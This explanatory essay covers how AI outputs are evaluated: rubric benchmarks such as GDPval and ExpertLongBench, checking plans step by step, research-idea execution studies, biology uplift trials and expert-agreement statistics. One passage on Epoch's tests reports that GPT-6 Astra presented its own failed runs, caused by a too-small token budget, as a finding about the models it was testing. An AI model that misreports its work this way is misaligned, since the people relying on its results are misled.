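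OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model, released in September 2026, scored 63.4% on the length-adjusted scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 52.1%. OpenAI tested the Claude models itself, with its own GPT-5.4 as the grader.

### ExpertLongBench: comparing an answer with an expert's

A HealthBench grader has a list of criteria to work from. *ExpertLongBench* adds an answer written by a person, and its method, CLEAR, compares the model's answer with it item by item. For summaries of court cases, the rubric has 26 items, including the cause of action, the law it rests on and the remedy that the plaintiff wants. Experts took more than ten hours to write that one rubric. The comparison then has three steps:

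1. A language model extracts everything in the expert's answer that bears on each item.
2. A language model does the same for the answer under test.
3. A third model call compares the two extracts for each item.

An item counts towards recall if the model's extract contains everything in the expert's, and towards precision if the expert's extract contains everything in the model's. Suppose an expert writing a well-water plan advises households with high test results to buy bottled water and to keep the well water out of infant formula, and the model's plan includes only the advice about bottled water. The item counts towards precision, because the expert gave the same advice, but not towards recall, because the warning about formula is missing. The final score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so high precision cannot make up for very low recall.

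In *ExpertLongBench*, the best of 11 models averaged an F1 of only 26.8% over 1,050 samples, although models produced some content for more than 67% of the required items. Citing this gap, *ExpertLongBench* warns that an answer can look like expert work and still mislead. The strict matching rule may explain some of the gap, since an item fails on precision if the answer includes even one true detail that the expert left out. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the 26.8% doesn't show what current models can do, but the difference between covering an item and getting it right matters for any rubric.

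### GDPval: professionals compare finished work

For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues chose nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. From these they selected 44 occupations that are done mostly on a computer and account for large shares of total pay. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and OpenAI made 220 of them public.

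Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished piece of work by a professional, such as a spreadsheet, report or slide deck. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes one where an account manager at a medical equipment company must prepare a quote from a price list and make sure it meets World Health Organization standards.

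To grade the 220 public tasks, another professional from the same occupation reads the request and the files, ranks two or more pieces of work without being told who or what produced them, and writes a detailed justification. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times and three graders judged each attempt, so grading one model took 1,980 comparisons and more than 2,000 hours of expert time.

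Human experts agreed with each other on 71% of comparisons. OpenAI trained an automated grader that agreed with the experts on 66%. Patwardhan and colleagues released the grader as a cheaper option, but they still recommend human experts and do not consider it a full substitute for them.

The comparisons may not have been completely blind, because the researchers removed model names from the files but did not change the writing style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok, made by xAI, occasionally referred to itself by name. A grader who recognised a model could have favoured it or marked it down, and the win rates do not show how often either happened.

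#### Why experts rejected the models' work

The written justifications are as useful as the scores. Patwardhan and colleagues sorted them by the main reason for each loss, with these results:

| Model | Main reasons for losing | Other findings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Failure to follow instructions | Strongest on appearance, such as slide layout |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Failure to follow instructions | Often promised files and did not provide them, ignored reference data or used the wrong format |
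| Grok 4 | Failure to follow instructions | Same missing files and format problems as Gemini, but few errors of accuracy |
| GPT-5 | Poor formatting | Fewest failures to follow instructions, and few errors of accuracy |

All four models sometimes invented data or miscalculated. Each loss has at most one label, so the results cannot show how often a badly formatted report also contained a wrong figure. Checking only the facts would still have missed many of the reasons professionals gave for preferring a colleague's work.

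Some of the work that lost a comparison was still usable. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5's losing outputs to a second group of experts. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", with roughly 3% in the worst category, which covers mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis or advice that would cause physical harm. In 23% of the ratings, the second expert preferred GPT-5's work. In the rest, a little under half, the work was acceptable but weaker than the human's. A slightly less detailed report and a dangerous one count as the same loss in a win rate.

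Presentation affected some verdicts. The researchers prompted GPT-5 to check its work carefully, convert its files to images and look for layout faults. This eliminated the stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, and cut the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors from 86% to 64%. GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points. Some of that gain may have come from more accurate content, since the researchers also asked for correctness. A professional can reasonably reject a slide deck that a client could not read. But Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about how OpenAI encouraged graders to look past superficial features and judge as a paying customer would.

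GDPval also makes one part of relevance, working out what the person really needs, easier than it is in most jobs. Graders considered 89% of the prompts well specified. In a separate experiment, the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length by removing details such as where to find data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened prompts because it struggled to work out the missing context. The health officer's request is closer to these prompts, since it does not mention the households.

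#### Results since 2025

In the original study, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work judged as good as or better than the professional's. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to Brand and Burnham. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. On these tasks, the best models went from losing about half of the comparisons to losing about 15% in well under a year. Brand and Burnham caution that OpenAI does not state how many people judged the later models. They also doubt that anyone knows the highest possible win rate, because some tasks leave little room to improve on the professional's work.

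Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* is a separate ranking of newer models that uses the GDPval tasks but compares models with each other. It reports Elo ratings, which rise when a model wins and fall when it loses, by an amount that depends on the opponent's rating. In late 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 was first with 1,866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 25 points, so the order of these three means little.

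When Brand and Burnham described the ranking in February, an AI model was judging the comparisons, which did not include the professionals' work. Such ratings can show that one model does better than another, but not that either does the job as well as a person.

### Where rubrics go wrong

A rubric can penalise a good answer that the rubric's author did not foresee. Suppose the well-water rubric gave two points for sending every monthly sample to a laboratory. A second plan might have the officer screen the wells each month with cheap test strips and send only suspicious samples to the laboratory. That could bring the cost under $5,000, and an expert would want to consider whether the strips are accurate enough. A grader who kept to the rubric would withhold the two points either way. A reviewer making a blind comparison could prefer the second plan.

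Reading some answers first can help the author of a rubric, but it can also tie the criteria to what those answers contain. Szymanski and colleagues had people write criteria from the request alone and then revise them after reading a model's output. Experts added some criteria in response to errors they found, and lay users added others in response to gaps. But the new criteria also became more alike, because all the groups based them on features already in the output. An author who had read only the original well-water plan might reward its tidy monthly schedule and never think of test strips. A sensible compromise is to write the rubric from the request, try it on several very different answers, revise it, and then score every answer again.

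Having a model write the rubric saves expert time but seems to make the scores less reliable. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a test called RubricBench in which the accuracy of LLM judges rose by about 27% when researchers replaced model-written criteria with expert-written ones.

A loosely worded criterion can give an answer credit for mentioning a point without getting it right. If the rubric gives two points for "states the limit for nitrate", the well-water plan gets both for its 44 mg/L. The version in the table avoids this by including the correct figure and unit. Criteria for advice can have the same problem. Under "tells households with high results what to do", a plan that told parents to boil the water would get credit, although boiling does not remove nitrate and concentrates it as the water evaporates. A better criterion would name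 bottled water and the warning about infant formula, but would also need to allow other safe sources so that other good answers weren't penalised.

Even when rubric items are carefully worded, work can get a high total score and still be unusable as submitted. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on jobs that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

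One reason may be that easier items account for much of the score. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with so small a token budget that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A report like that could earn points for its method, charts and clear writing even though its main conclusion was wrong. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two newer ones in the title, met Epoch's standard for employees.

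These results are compatible with the high win rates on GDPval. Epoch's tasks require models to gather context, while GDPval supplies most of it. The standards also differ, because a model can win a GDPval comparison with work that still needs corrections if the professional's version is worse.

If the well-water plan met every other criterion in the table and dropped the fertiliser paragraph, it would score 10/12, or 83%, even with the dangerous limit still in place. Some newer tests restrict how far points for one part of an answer can make up for faults in another. *ClinConsensus* requires answers to reach a coverage threshold. *InclusionMed* describes PhysicianBench, a test of work with patient records, which counts a run as successful only if it passes both the rubric and a set of automatic checks on the records. Artificial Analysis is stricter in its version of a legal test by the software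 company Harvey. It gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination (an important statement that the source documents do not support), even if the work meets every criterion.

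## Judging whether a proposed plan would work

A plan can fail because the person who asked for it lacks the means to carry it out, or because it would not achieve its goal even if they did. To find these faults, the reviewer has to imagine carrying out the plan from start to finish. Checking the plan's claims or scoring it against a rubric does not require this.

### Working through the steps

The reviewer begins by rewriting the plan as a list of things that someone does. This can expose gaps, because a plan can move from one heading to the next without explaining who does what in between. For each step, the reviewer then checks:

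- the inputs, meaning the materials, equipment and information that the step needs, and whether an earlier step supplies them
- the quantities, such as how many bottles, tests or visits it takes
- the order, since some steps only make sense before or after others
- the timing, including how long the step takes and how long its product will keep
- the skill involved, and whether someone with that skill is available

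The reviewer then adds up the money, hours and materials for the whole plan and compares the totals with what the person has. Last, the reviewer asks what would happen to the rest of the plan if each step failed. The well-water plan has four steps and lacks a fifth that it needs:

| Step | What the reviewer checks | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|
| Visit 20 wells every month and fill a bottle at each | Skill, hours, transport | The officer can do this, but the tests leave no money for fuel |
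| Keep the bottles until the laboratory tests them | Timing | Untreated samples keep for 48 hours if cold, and the plan stores them for weeks |
| Have the laboratory run 240 tests | Quantities, money | The tests cost $6,000 at $25 each, and the budget is $5,000 |
| Compare each result with the limit | Inputs | The limit in the plan is more than four times too high |
| Tell households with high results what to do | Order | The step is missing, so a high result leads to nothing |

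Some of these faults do more damage than others. The officer would notice the budget running out and still have ten months of results. The wrong limit is dangerous while it is in use, because a family could keep mixing formula with unsafe water, but the officer could correct the error later by comparing the stored results with the right limit.

The storage fault is different because nobody can repair it afterwards, so the plan fails at this step as a survey of nitrate. The fault may also go unnoticed, since the laboratory can get a reading from a spoiled sample as easily as from a fresh one. Unless the laboratory checks the collection dates and rejects the bottles, the officer could spend the whole budget without learning that anything was wrong.

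In a useful review, the reviewer also suggests how to fix the plan and checks the revised version in the same way. One fix would be for the officer to deliver the bottles within two days, but if a round of 20 wells took three days, the earliest samples would be too old. Adding acid would make the samples last longer, but the officer would then need a supply of it and someone trained to handle it.

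The budget problem is different because it comes partly from the request itself. Dividing $5,000 by 240 tests gives $20.83 a test, with nothing left for travel, and both Wisconsin laboratories charge more than that. At their prices, no plan that sends every monthly sample to a laboratory could do what the officer asked, and a good answer would include that warning. Testing every second month would take 120 tests and cost $3,000 at one laboratory or $4,200 at the other. Whether six results a year are enough depends on how quickly nitrate rises and falls in these wells, which a groundwater expert would need to judge.

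### Why good steps cannot make up for a bad one

A plan fails if any essential step is wrong, but a rubric that adds up points can let the correct steps make up for the error. A plan with 19 of its 20 steps right could score 95% and still fail completely. Another plan could get the same score when its only mistake is the colour of the bottle labels.

A plan with no obvious mistake can still be unlikely to succeed. If each of 20 essential steps has a 97% chance of going well, and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them do is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. The table shows how quickly the odds fall as plans get longer.

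| Chance that each step succeeds | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 97% | 86% | 74% | 54% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

For a 20-step plan to have a 90% chance of success, each step would need to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

Steps are independent when the success or failure of one does not change the chances of the others. This is rarely true of real plans. An officer who labels one bottle carefully will probably label the next one carefully too, and a broken refrigerator can spoil a whole batch. If all 20 steps in the example always succeeded or failed together, the plan would succeed 97% of the time. If no two steps ever failed in the same attempt, the 3% chances of failure would add up to 60%, leaving a 40% chance of success. A reviewer who doesn't know how the steps affect each other can only say that the plan's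 chance of success is between 40% and 97%.

If the steps are not independent, the reviewer can multiply the chance of the first step by the chance of the second given that the first succeeded, and so on. But these chances are hard to estimate, and few reviewers could tell from reading a plan whether a step would succeed 97% or 99% of the time. Over 20 steps, 97% per step gives the plan a 54% chance of success, while 99% gives it an 82% chance. It is usually more helpful to name the essential steps and say which is the least certain.

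The calculation also allows only one attempt at each step. If the officer could repeat any failed step once, with the same 97% chance, the plan's overall chance of success would rise from 54% to 98%. But people only repeat a step if they notice that it failed, which is another reason to look hardest at silent failures like the spoiled samples. Not every step is essential, either, since dropping one bottle out of 240 would lose only one result.

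### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

How well experts predict whether a plan will work is difficult to measure, because most plans they review are never carried out under controlled conditions. One exception is a pair of studies of research proposals in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language and includes language models.

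The earlier study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), recruited 104 NLP researchers. Forty-nine wrote a proposal each and 79 reviewed proposals, with 24 doing both. For every human proposal, a system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced one on the same topic. One of the study's authors also hand-picked AI proposals from the system's output to form a third set.

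Everyone used the same template, which asked for a step-by-step experiment plan and a fallback. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style so that reviewers would not recognise the source. In a small test, expert judges who tried to tell the rewritten AI proposals from the human ones were right only half the time.

The reviewers gave scores from 1 to 10 and rated the two parts of feasibility separately. On their form, "feasibility" meant whether a researcher could do the project, and "expected effectiveness" meant whether the method would then work. They rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ideas, by a statistically significant margin (5.64 against 4.84). The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility (6.34 against 6.61) and slightly higher on expected effectiveness (5.47 against 5.13), but both differences could be due to chance.

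Feasibility scores barely correlated with overall scores (0.097), while excitement scores correlated strongly with them (0.854). Giving feasibility so little weight may be sensible when choosing research projects, since a dull study that is easy to do has little value, but it would be a bad way to choose a plan for testing wells. The result also suggests that a reviewer who gives only an overall score may leave feasibility out of it.

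The human proposals were probably not the best these researchers could offer. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers came up with a new idea for the study, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their past ideas.

#### Carrying out the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 other researchers carry out some of the proposals. Each researcher received a randomly assigned human or AI idea within a preferred topic, without knowing which it was. Nineteen received human ideas and 24 received AI ideas. The researchers had three months and worked an average of 103 hours, at $20 an hour plus a bonus. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. Each wrote a four-page paper, and 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from.

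The table gives the average scores for these 43 ideas, before anyone worked on them and after the experiments.

| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored clearly higher than the human ones on every measure as written proposals, but lower on every measure after the experiments. Their effectiveness score fell from 6.00 to 4.13, while the score for the human ideas barely changed. Poorer work by the people who carried out the AI ideas does not seem to explain the drop, because the reviewers gave both groups almost the same marks for code quality and for keeping to the original proposal.

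#### What the reviewers missed on paper

Reviewers of the written proposals often assumed that the experiments would succeed. One wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper if the experiments worked, but admitted that this was hard to predict. After the experiments, reviewers could look at results, and one AI idea for making chatbots more empathetic turned out to be hardly better than just asking the model to show empathy.

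The reviewers of the finished papers also found faults that were already visible in the proposals. They objected to missing comparisons with established methods, measures that other researchers do not use, and methods that needed too much computing. Si and colleagues found that reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked such weaknesses. A reviewer who checked the experiment plan step by step, asking what each test would be compared with and how much computing it needed, might have caught some of them.

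Six AI ideas called for experts or native speakers to rate large numbers of model answers. The researchers lacked the time and money for this, so they used automatic scoring instead. In at least one case, the planned human ratings had been a major reason for the idea's high excitement score, and a later reviewer criticised the paper for not having them. None of the human ideas needed this change. Leaving out all six AI ideas did not alter the main result, so this problem explains only a small part of the fall in scores.

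#### How far to trust the reversal

Whether the human ideas finally rank significantly higher than the AI ideas depends on how the reviews are counted. If each of the 181 reviews is treated as separate evidence, the human ideas score significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness and the overall mark. However, the four or five reviews of each paper are not independent, because they all depend on how the same project turned out. Averaging the reviews of each paper leaves 43 data points, and none of the differences between human and AI ideas is then significant. For effectiveness, the gap is 0.66 points with a p-value of 0.27, so a gap at least this large would be unsurprising even if the two groups were equally good.

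There is better evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell further than the human ideas' scores. The AI ideas' effectiveness scores fell by 1.83 points more, and this difference remains significant with 43 data points (p = 0.003). It is the sum of the AI ideas' 1.17-point lead beforehand and their 0.66-point deficit afterwards.

Luck in the first reviews may explain some of the fall. Across the full sets of 49 in the 2024 study, the AI ideas averaged about 5.5 for expected effectiveness, but the 24 that researchers carried out had averaged 6.00. If part of that higher score was luck, such as generous reviewers, a second group of reviewers would probably have given lower marks even without the experiments, which could account for about half a point of the 1.88-point drop. Disappointing results may also have made reviewers harsher about everything else, since the AI ideas' novelty scores fell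 by a full point and running an experiment does not make an idea less new.

The study also covers only plans about prompting, meaning ways of wording requests to language models, because such projects are cheap and quick. Si and colleagues warn that the findings may not apply to larger projects or other fields. The model that wrote the AI ideas dates from June 2024, so the scores don't show how good plans from current models are. They are better evidence of how reviewers judge proposals, since reviewers read them in 2024 much as they would now.

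#### Choosing between ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked NLP researchers which of two methods from published papers had done better on standard tests. Five researchers with relevant backgrounds judged each of 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes on each. The majority chose correctly for 22 pairs (48.9%), which is no better than chance. Counting only the most accurate person on each topic, identified afterwards, raised the score to only 60%.

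The pairs were hard to judge, and 45 is a small sample. Both methods in each pair had been good enough for someone to test and publish, so the experts had to rank two workable ideas. Spotting a plan that cannot work is a different skill. A water chemist can see that a sample will spoil in a cupboard without being able to predict which of two workable methods will do better.

Models may have the same trouble judging ideas on paper, although a version of GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues trained on past results got 64.4% of these pairs right. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) compared untested rewrites of ideas with the originals, which researchers had carried out. A judge that read only the final text preferred the untested version in 10 of 26 pairs.

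### Results with newer models

No one seems to have repeated the 2025 study by having people carry out ideas from newer models. The closest work is a blind review in *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), in which 11 experienced reviewers assessed 192 documents. Half were proposals from six language models, and half were papers that researchers published in 2026. On a scale of 0 to 100, the AI proposals scored lower than the papers by 4 points on presentation, 12 on feasibility (64 against 75) and 20 on expected success (50 against 71).

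DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest of the six models in this review, scored higher than the human papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, but lower on feasibility and expected success. A reviewer who looked only at how well a proposal was written and argued would have preferred the model's proposals to the average human paper.

The comparison probably favours the human work, because researchers had already carried out the ideas in the papers but not the AI proposals. The blinding was also weak. Reviewers labelled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated and could have marked them down for it. The six models include several small or inexpensive ones and none of the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the gap may be narrower for the leading models. Since nobody carried out the AI proposals, the scores for expected success are the same sort of prediction that proved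 unreliable in the earlier study.

In economics, *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compares AI-generated research papers with human ones and attributes 29% of the quality gap to execution and the rest to the idea. A weak question needs a different fix from mediocre methods, and a reviewer could not tell from a single score for the finished paper which was the problem.

Other researchers have used AI to carry out research ideas as well as propose them. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), one model proposes ways to improve language model training, and the same model or another writes and runs the code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 successfully executed 84% of its own ideas on one task and 90% on another, while GPT-5 successfully executed 42% and 78% of Claude's ideas on the same tasks. This may be because a plan can leave out details that the model that wrote it would fill in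 correctly but another model would not.

The same plan can therefore be feasible for one person and not for another, so the reviewer needs to know who will carry it out. A laboratory chemist who read "preserve the samples" would know what to do, but the county health officer might put them in the refrigerator and assume that was enough.

### Measuring whether a model would help someone do harm

Safety evaluators have a harder version of the same problem, because they cannot carry out a dangerous plan to see whether a model has made it more likely to work. Instead, they test novices on difficult questions, have them attempt safe laboratory tasks that require similar skills, or ask experts to score written plans. These studies usually compare people who have a language model with people who have only the internet, and call the difference between the two groups' results uplift.

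#### Scoring plans on paper

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports an early study of this kind, run at the research organisation RAND. Teams of researchers played the part of a group planning a biological attack. Eight teams were randomly assigned to use both a language model and the internet, and four to use only the internet. Experts then scored the written plans for viability, judging whether the biology and the practical arrangements were feasible.

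The teams with a language model did not write measurably more viable plans, and RAND concluded that the models available at the time did not measurably change the risk of an attack. But with only 12 teams, some probably more skilled than others, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Officials also need to know more than the average score, since a single workable plan could be enough to cause harm. The experts were scoring plans that nobody would test, a situation in which the NLP reviewers did poorly. The models of that period are also far behind current ones.

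#### Answering difficult questions

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested people on computer-based problems, which are easier to mark than plans. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biology experiments, and the problems came from eight sets of tasks. Some participants could use several leading models from mid-2025, while others could use only ordinary internet searches. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

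Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%, roughly a 3.4-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Novices with a model also did better than experts without one on three of the four task sets where a comparison was possible, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

The exception was a long design task, probably the closest of the eight tasks to writing a plan. Novices without a model scored 0.58 and those with one scored 0.53, a difference too small to mean much. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for this task, so participants without a model did not have to find it. They also left out part of the instructions by mistake, and the models sometimes refused to help. The result is weak evidence that models are less useful for plans than for short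 answers.

Participants were far too confident. Answers that novices said they were 100% sure of scored about 0.45 on average with a model and about 0.35 without one. People who feel certain are less likely to ask someone to check a plan before they spend money on it. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so some participants evidently ignored good advice or failed to ask for it.

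#### Doing the work in a laboratory

A correct answer on a screen does not show that someone could do the work in a laboratory. To test whether AI helps novices do that work, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 people with minimal laboratory experience work in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked alone on five tasks, without instructions or help from staff. Assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

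The main measure was whether a participant completed a sequence of three of the tasks. Four of the 77 people with a model did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without one (6.6%), which is not a significant difference. The group with a model had more successes on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant across all participants either.

A pass-or-fail result doesn't distinguish someone who stopped at the start from someone who stopped just before the end, so Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps and recorded how far each person got. The group with a model had a higher completion rate at 21 of these steps. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that people with a model were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, but the plausible range, 0.74 to 2.62, includes no benefit.

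One of the three tasks in the main sequence had a success rate of 69% with a model and 55% without, but very few people in either group finished all three. This fits the general point about long plans. However, multiplying the success rates of the individual tasks would not give the chance of finishing all three, because success on one task was not independent of success on another. Some tasks opened only after a participant had completed an earlier one, and participants chose how to divide their time.

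The trial also shows that language models can speed up the early part of a plan without making it more likely to work. On one task, participants with a model asked for their first materials sooner than the others, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones, because the models often got the specifics wrong. An expert might have noticed these mistakes, but Hong and colleagues point out that a novice may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask a useful follow-up question. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show hand movements that are hard to describe in text.

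Specialists and people with a record of accurate forecasting had predicted that 27% of participants with a model and 12% of those without one would complete the sequence. The first prediction was about five times the actual rate, and the second was nearly twice the actual rate. One of the individual tasks, however, proved much easier than the researchers had expected. Like the NLP reviewers, these experts misjudged the outcome despite having a detailed description of the work.

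So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In some ways, conditions were also easier than they would be outside a study, because the organisers provided the laboratory and materials and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one project. Both the models and the way people used them date from mid-2025, so the results are not a reliable guide to what a novice could do with a current model.

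### When to test a plan instead of reading it

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks laboratory trials above tests on a computer, and both above theoretical arguments. But a good laboratory trial can cost millions of dollars, and researchers might manage one a year while developers release new models every few months. A badly designed trial can also give false reassurance, for example if the tasks are so hard that almost everyone fails with or without a model.

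SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that develops computer-based tests, suggests using the two methods together. Researchers would record where participants in a laboratory trial got stuck or followed bad advice, then write inexpensive test questions about those points. A new model that answered them correctly would probably be more useful in the laboratory than the one used in the trial. Researchers still know little about how closely scores on such questions track success in a laboratory, so they would need to check the first few sets of questions against another trial.

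A reviewer of an ordinary plan can often recommend a small trial of the step that seems most likely to make it fail. For the well-water plan, the officer could fill two bottles at each of five wells. The laboratory would test one bottle from each pair within 48 hours and the other after the weeks of storage that the plan allows. The ten tests would cost $250 at $25 each. A clear difference within the pairs would show that storage was ruining the samples. Even if the pairs matched, the officer would do better to keep to the 48-hour rule, because bacteria might be more active in other wells or in warmer months.

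## How far experts agree and how often they are wrong

The trial with paired bottles would show whether a reviewer was right about storage. Evaluators rarely have such a test for every verdict, so they often give the same output to a second expert and report how often the two agree. Agreement is easy to measure because nobody needs to know the right answer. Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, matters more to the health officer, but measuring it requires a way to find the right answer without relying on the reviewers.

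### Agreement without accuracy

Two reviewers who remember 44 as a figure for nitrate and skim over the unit would agree completely that the limit in the well-water plan is correct, even though it is wrong.

Suppose two experts check the same 200 claims and pass or fail each one:

| | Second expert passes | Second expert fails |
|---|---|---|
| First expert passes | 160 | 14 |
| First expert fails | 14 | 12 |

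The two experts agree on 172 of the 200 claims, or 86%. On each of the other 28, one expert is right and the other is wrong. Their average accuracy is therefore between 7%, if all 172 shared verdicts are wrong, and 93%, if all are correct. Competent experts are probably much closer to 93%, but we can't tell how close from the agreement rate alone.

Agreement also seems to fall as tasks require more judgement. Two people checking biographies against Wikipedia gave the same label to between 88% and 96% of facts, while professionals comparing finished work for GDPval agreed 71% of the time.

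### Cohen's kappa

Two experts who pass nearly everything will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. For the 200 claims, the calculation has three steps:

1. Each expert passes 174 claims (87%) and fails 26 (13%).
2. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass a claim 0.87 × 0.87 = 75.7% of the time and both would fail it 0.13 × 0.13 = 1.7% of the time. Chance alone would therefore produce 77.4% agreement.
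3. The experts beat chance by 86 − 77.4 = 8.6 percentage points, out of a possible 100 − 77.4 = 22.6. Kappa is 8.6/22.6, or about 0.38.

Kappa is low because the experts passed most claims. Chance alone would produce 77.4% agreement, and the 28 split verdicts use up much of the remaining 22.6 points. If the experts had still split on 28 claims but had agreed to pass 86 and fail 86, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.72.

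The low kappa reflects a real problem, although some researchers treat it as a flaw in the statistic. When one expert passes a claim, the other agrees 92% of the time (160 of 174), but when one fails a claim, the other agrees only 46% of the time (12 of 26). The lower figure matters more to someone who wants to find the errors in a text.

Gwet's AC1, another agreement statistic, gives a lower estimate of chance agreement when one verdict dominates. For this table, the estimate is 2 × 0.87 × 0.13 = 22.6%, for a score of 63.4/77.4, or 0.82. The same reviews can therefore look poor or excellent depending on the statistic, so evaluators should publish the four counts along with the score.

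### Testing specialists with hidden items

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) measured experts' accuracy by hiding claims with known answers among those they reviewed. The claims came from deep research reports, which are long documents that AI agents write after searching the literature.

The experts were PhD students who had each published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author in the field they were checking. They wrote research questions about their own specialisms, AI systems wrote reports in response, and each expert chose the three reports they felt most confident about. They then checked about 40 sentences from each report, mostly sentences that were important or that an automated checker had flagged as doubtful.

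About a quarter of the items in each batch were tests. Huang and colleagues made most of these by introducing a mistake into a genuine sentence, for example by reversing cause and effect or applying a finding to people it did not cover. The rest were narrow claims that a cited source clearly supported. The experts knew they had to pass hidden tests to receive full pay, but they did not know which items were tests.

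Without AI help, the experts correctly classified 87 of the 143 test items (60.8%). They then went through three rounds of auditing. In each round, an AI agent checked the same claims and gave a verdict with reasons. Where the agent disagreed with the current verdict, the expert compared the arguments and decided whether to change it. The next round started from the revised verdicts, usually with a stronger agent. The experts' accuracy rose to about 80% after the first audit, 86% after the second and 90.9% (130 of 143) after the third.

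#### What the 60.8% measures

Of the 143 test items, 120 were false by construction. Anyone who marked every claim as unsupported would have scored 84%, far more than the specialists scored on their own. The score therefore mainly measures how well they detected errors and gives little indication of how often they would reject a true claim.

The experts got 56 items wrong. Only 23 items were true, so at least 33 of the mistakes were planted errors they missed. They missed between 28% and 47% of the planted errors, depending on how many true items they got wrong.

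Specialists may be wrong about fewer than two in every five claims they ordinarily read, because planted errors raised the share of false claims in the test. Without the planted errors, about 27% of the claims in the study were unsupported. An expert who accepted every true claim and caught 53% of the false ones would judge 60.8% of the test items correctly, but about 87% of this more ordinary mix, if real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. Even the higher score should not reassure readers much, since the expert would still miss nearly half of the errors.

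The sample of experts was also small. There were fifteen reports, three per expert, so presumably five people took part, each in a different field.

#### How much of the gain came from AI

Huang and colleagues revealed the test items about a month after the final audit, so the experts could not have improved by learning which claims were tests. After seeing how the researchers had made the items, the experts accepted 142 of the 143 intended answers. This suggests the answers were sound, although accepting an answer is easier than working it out independently.

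The table shows what happened to the test items in the first audit:

| Expert's first verdict | Agent's verdict | Expert's verdict after the audit | Share of test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |

In this round, the experts corrected mistakes only where the agent had the right answer. Wrong arguments misled them on 2.8% of items, leaving a net gain of almost 20 percentage points.

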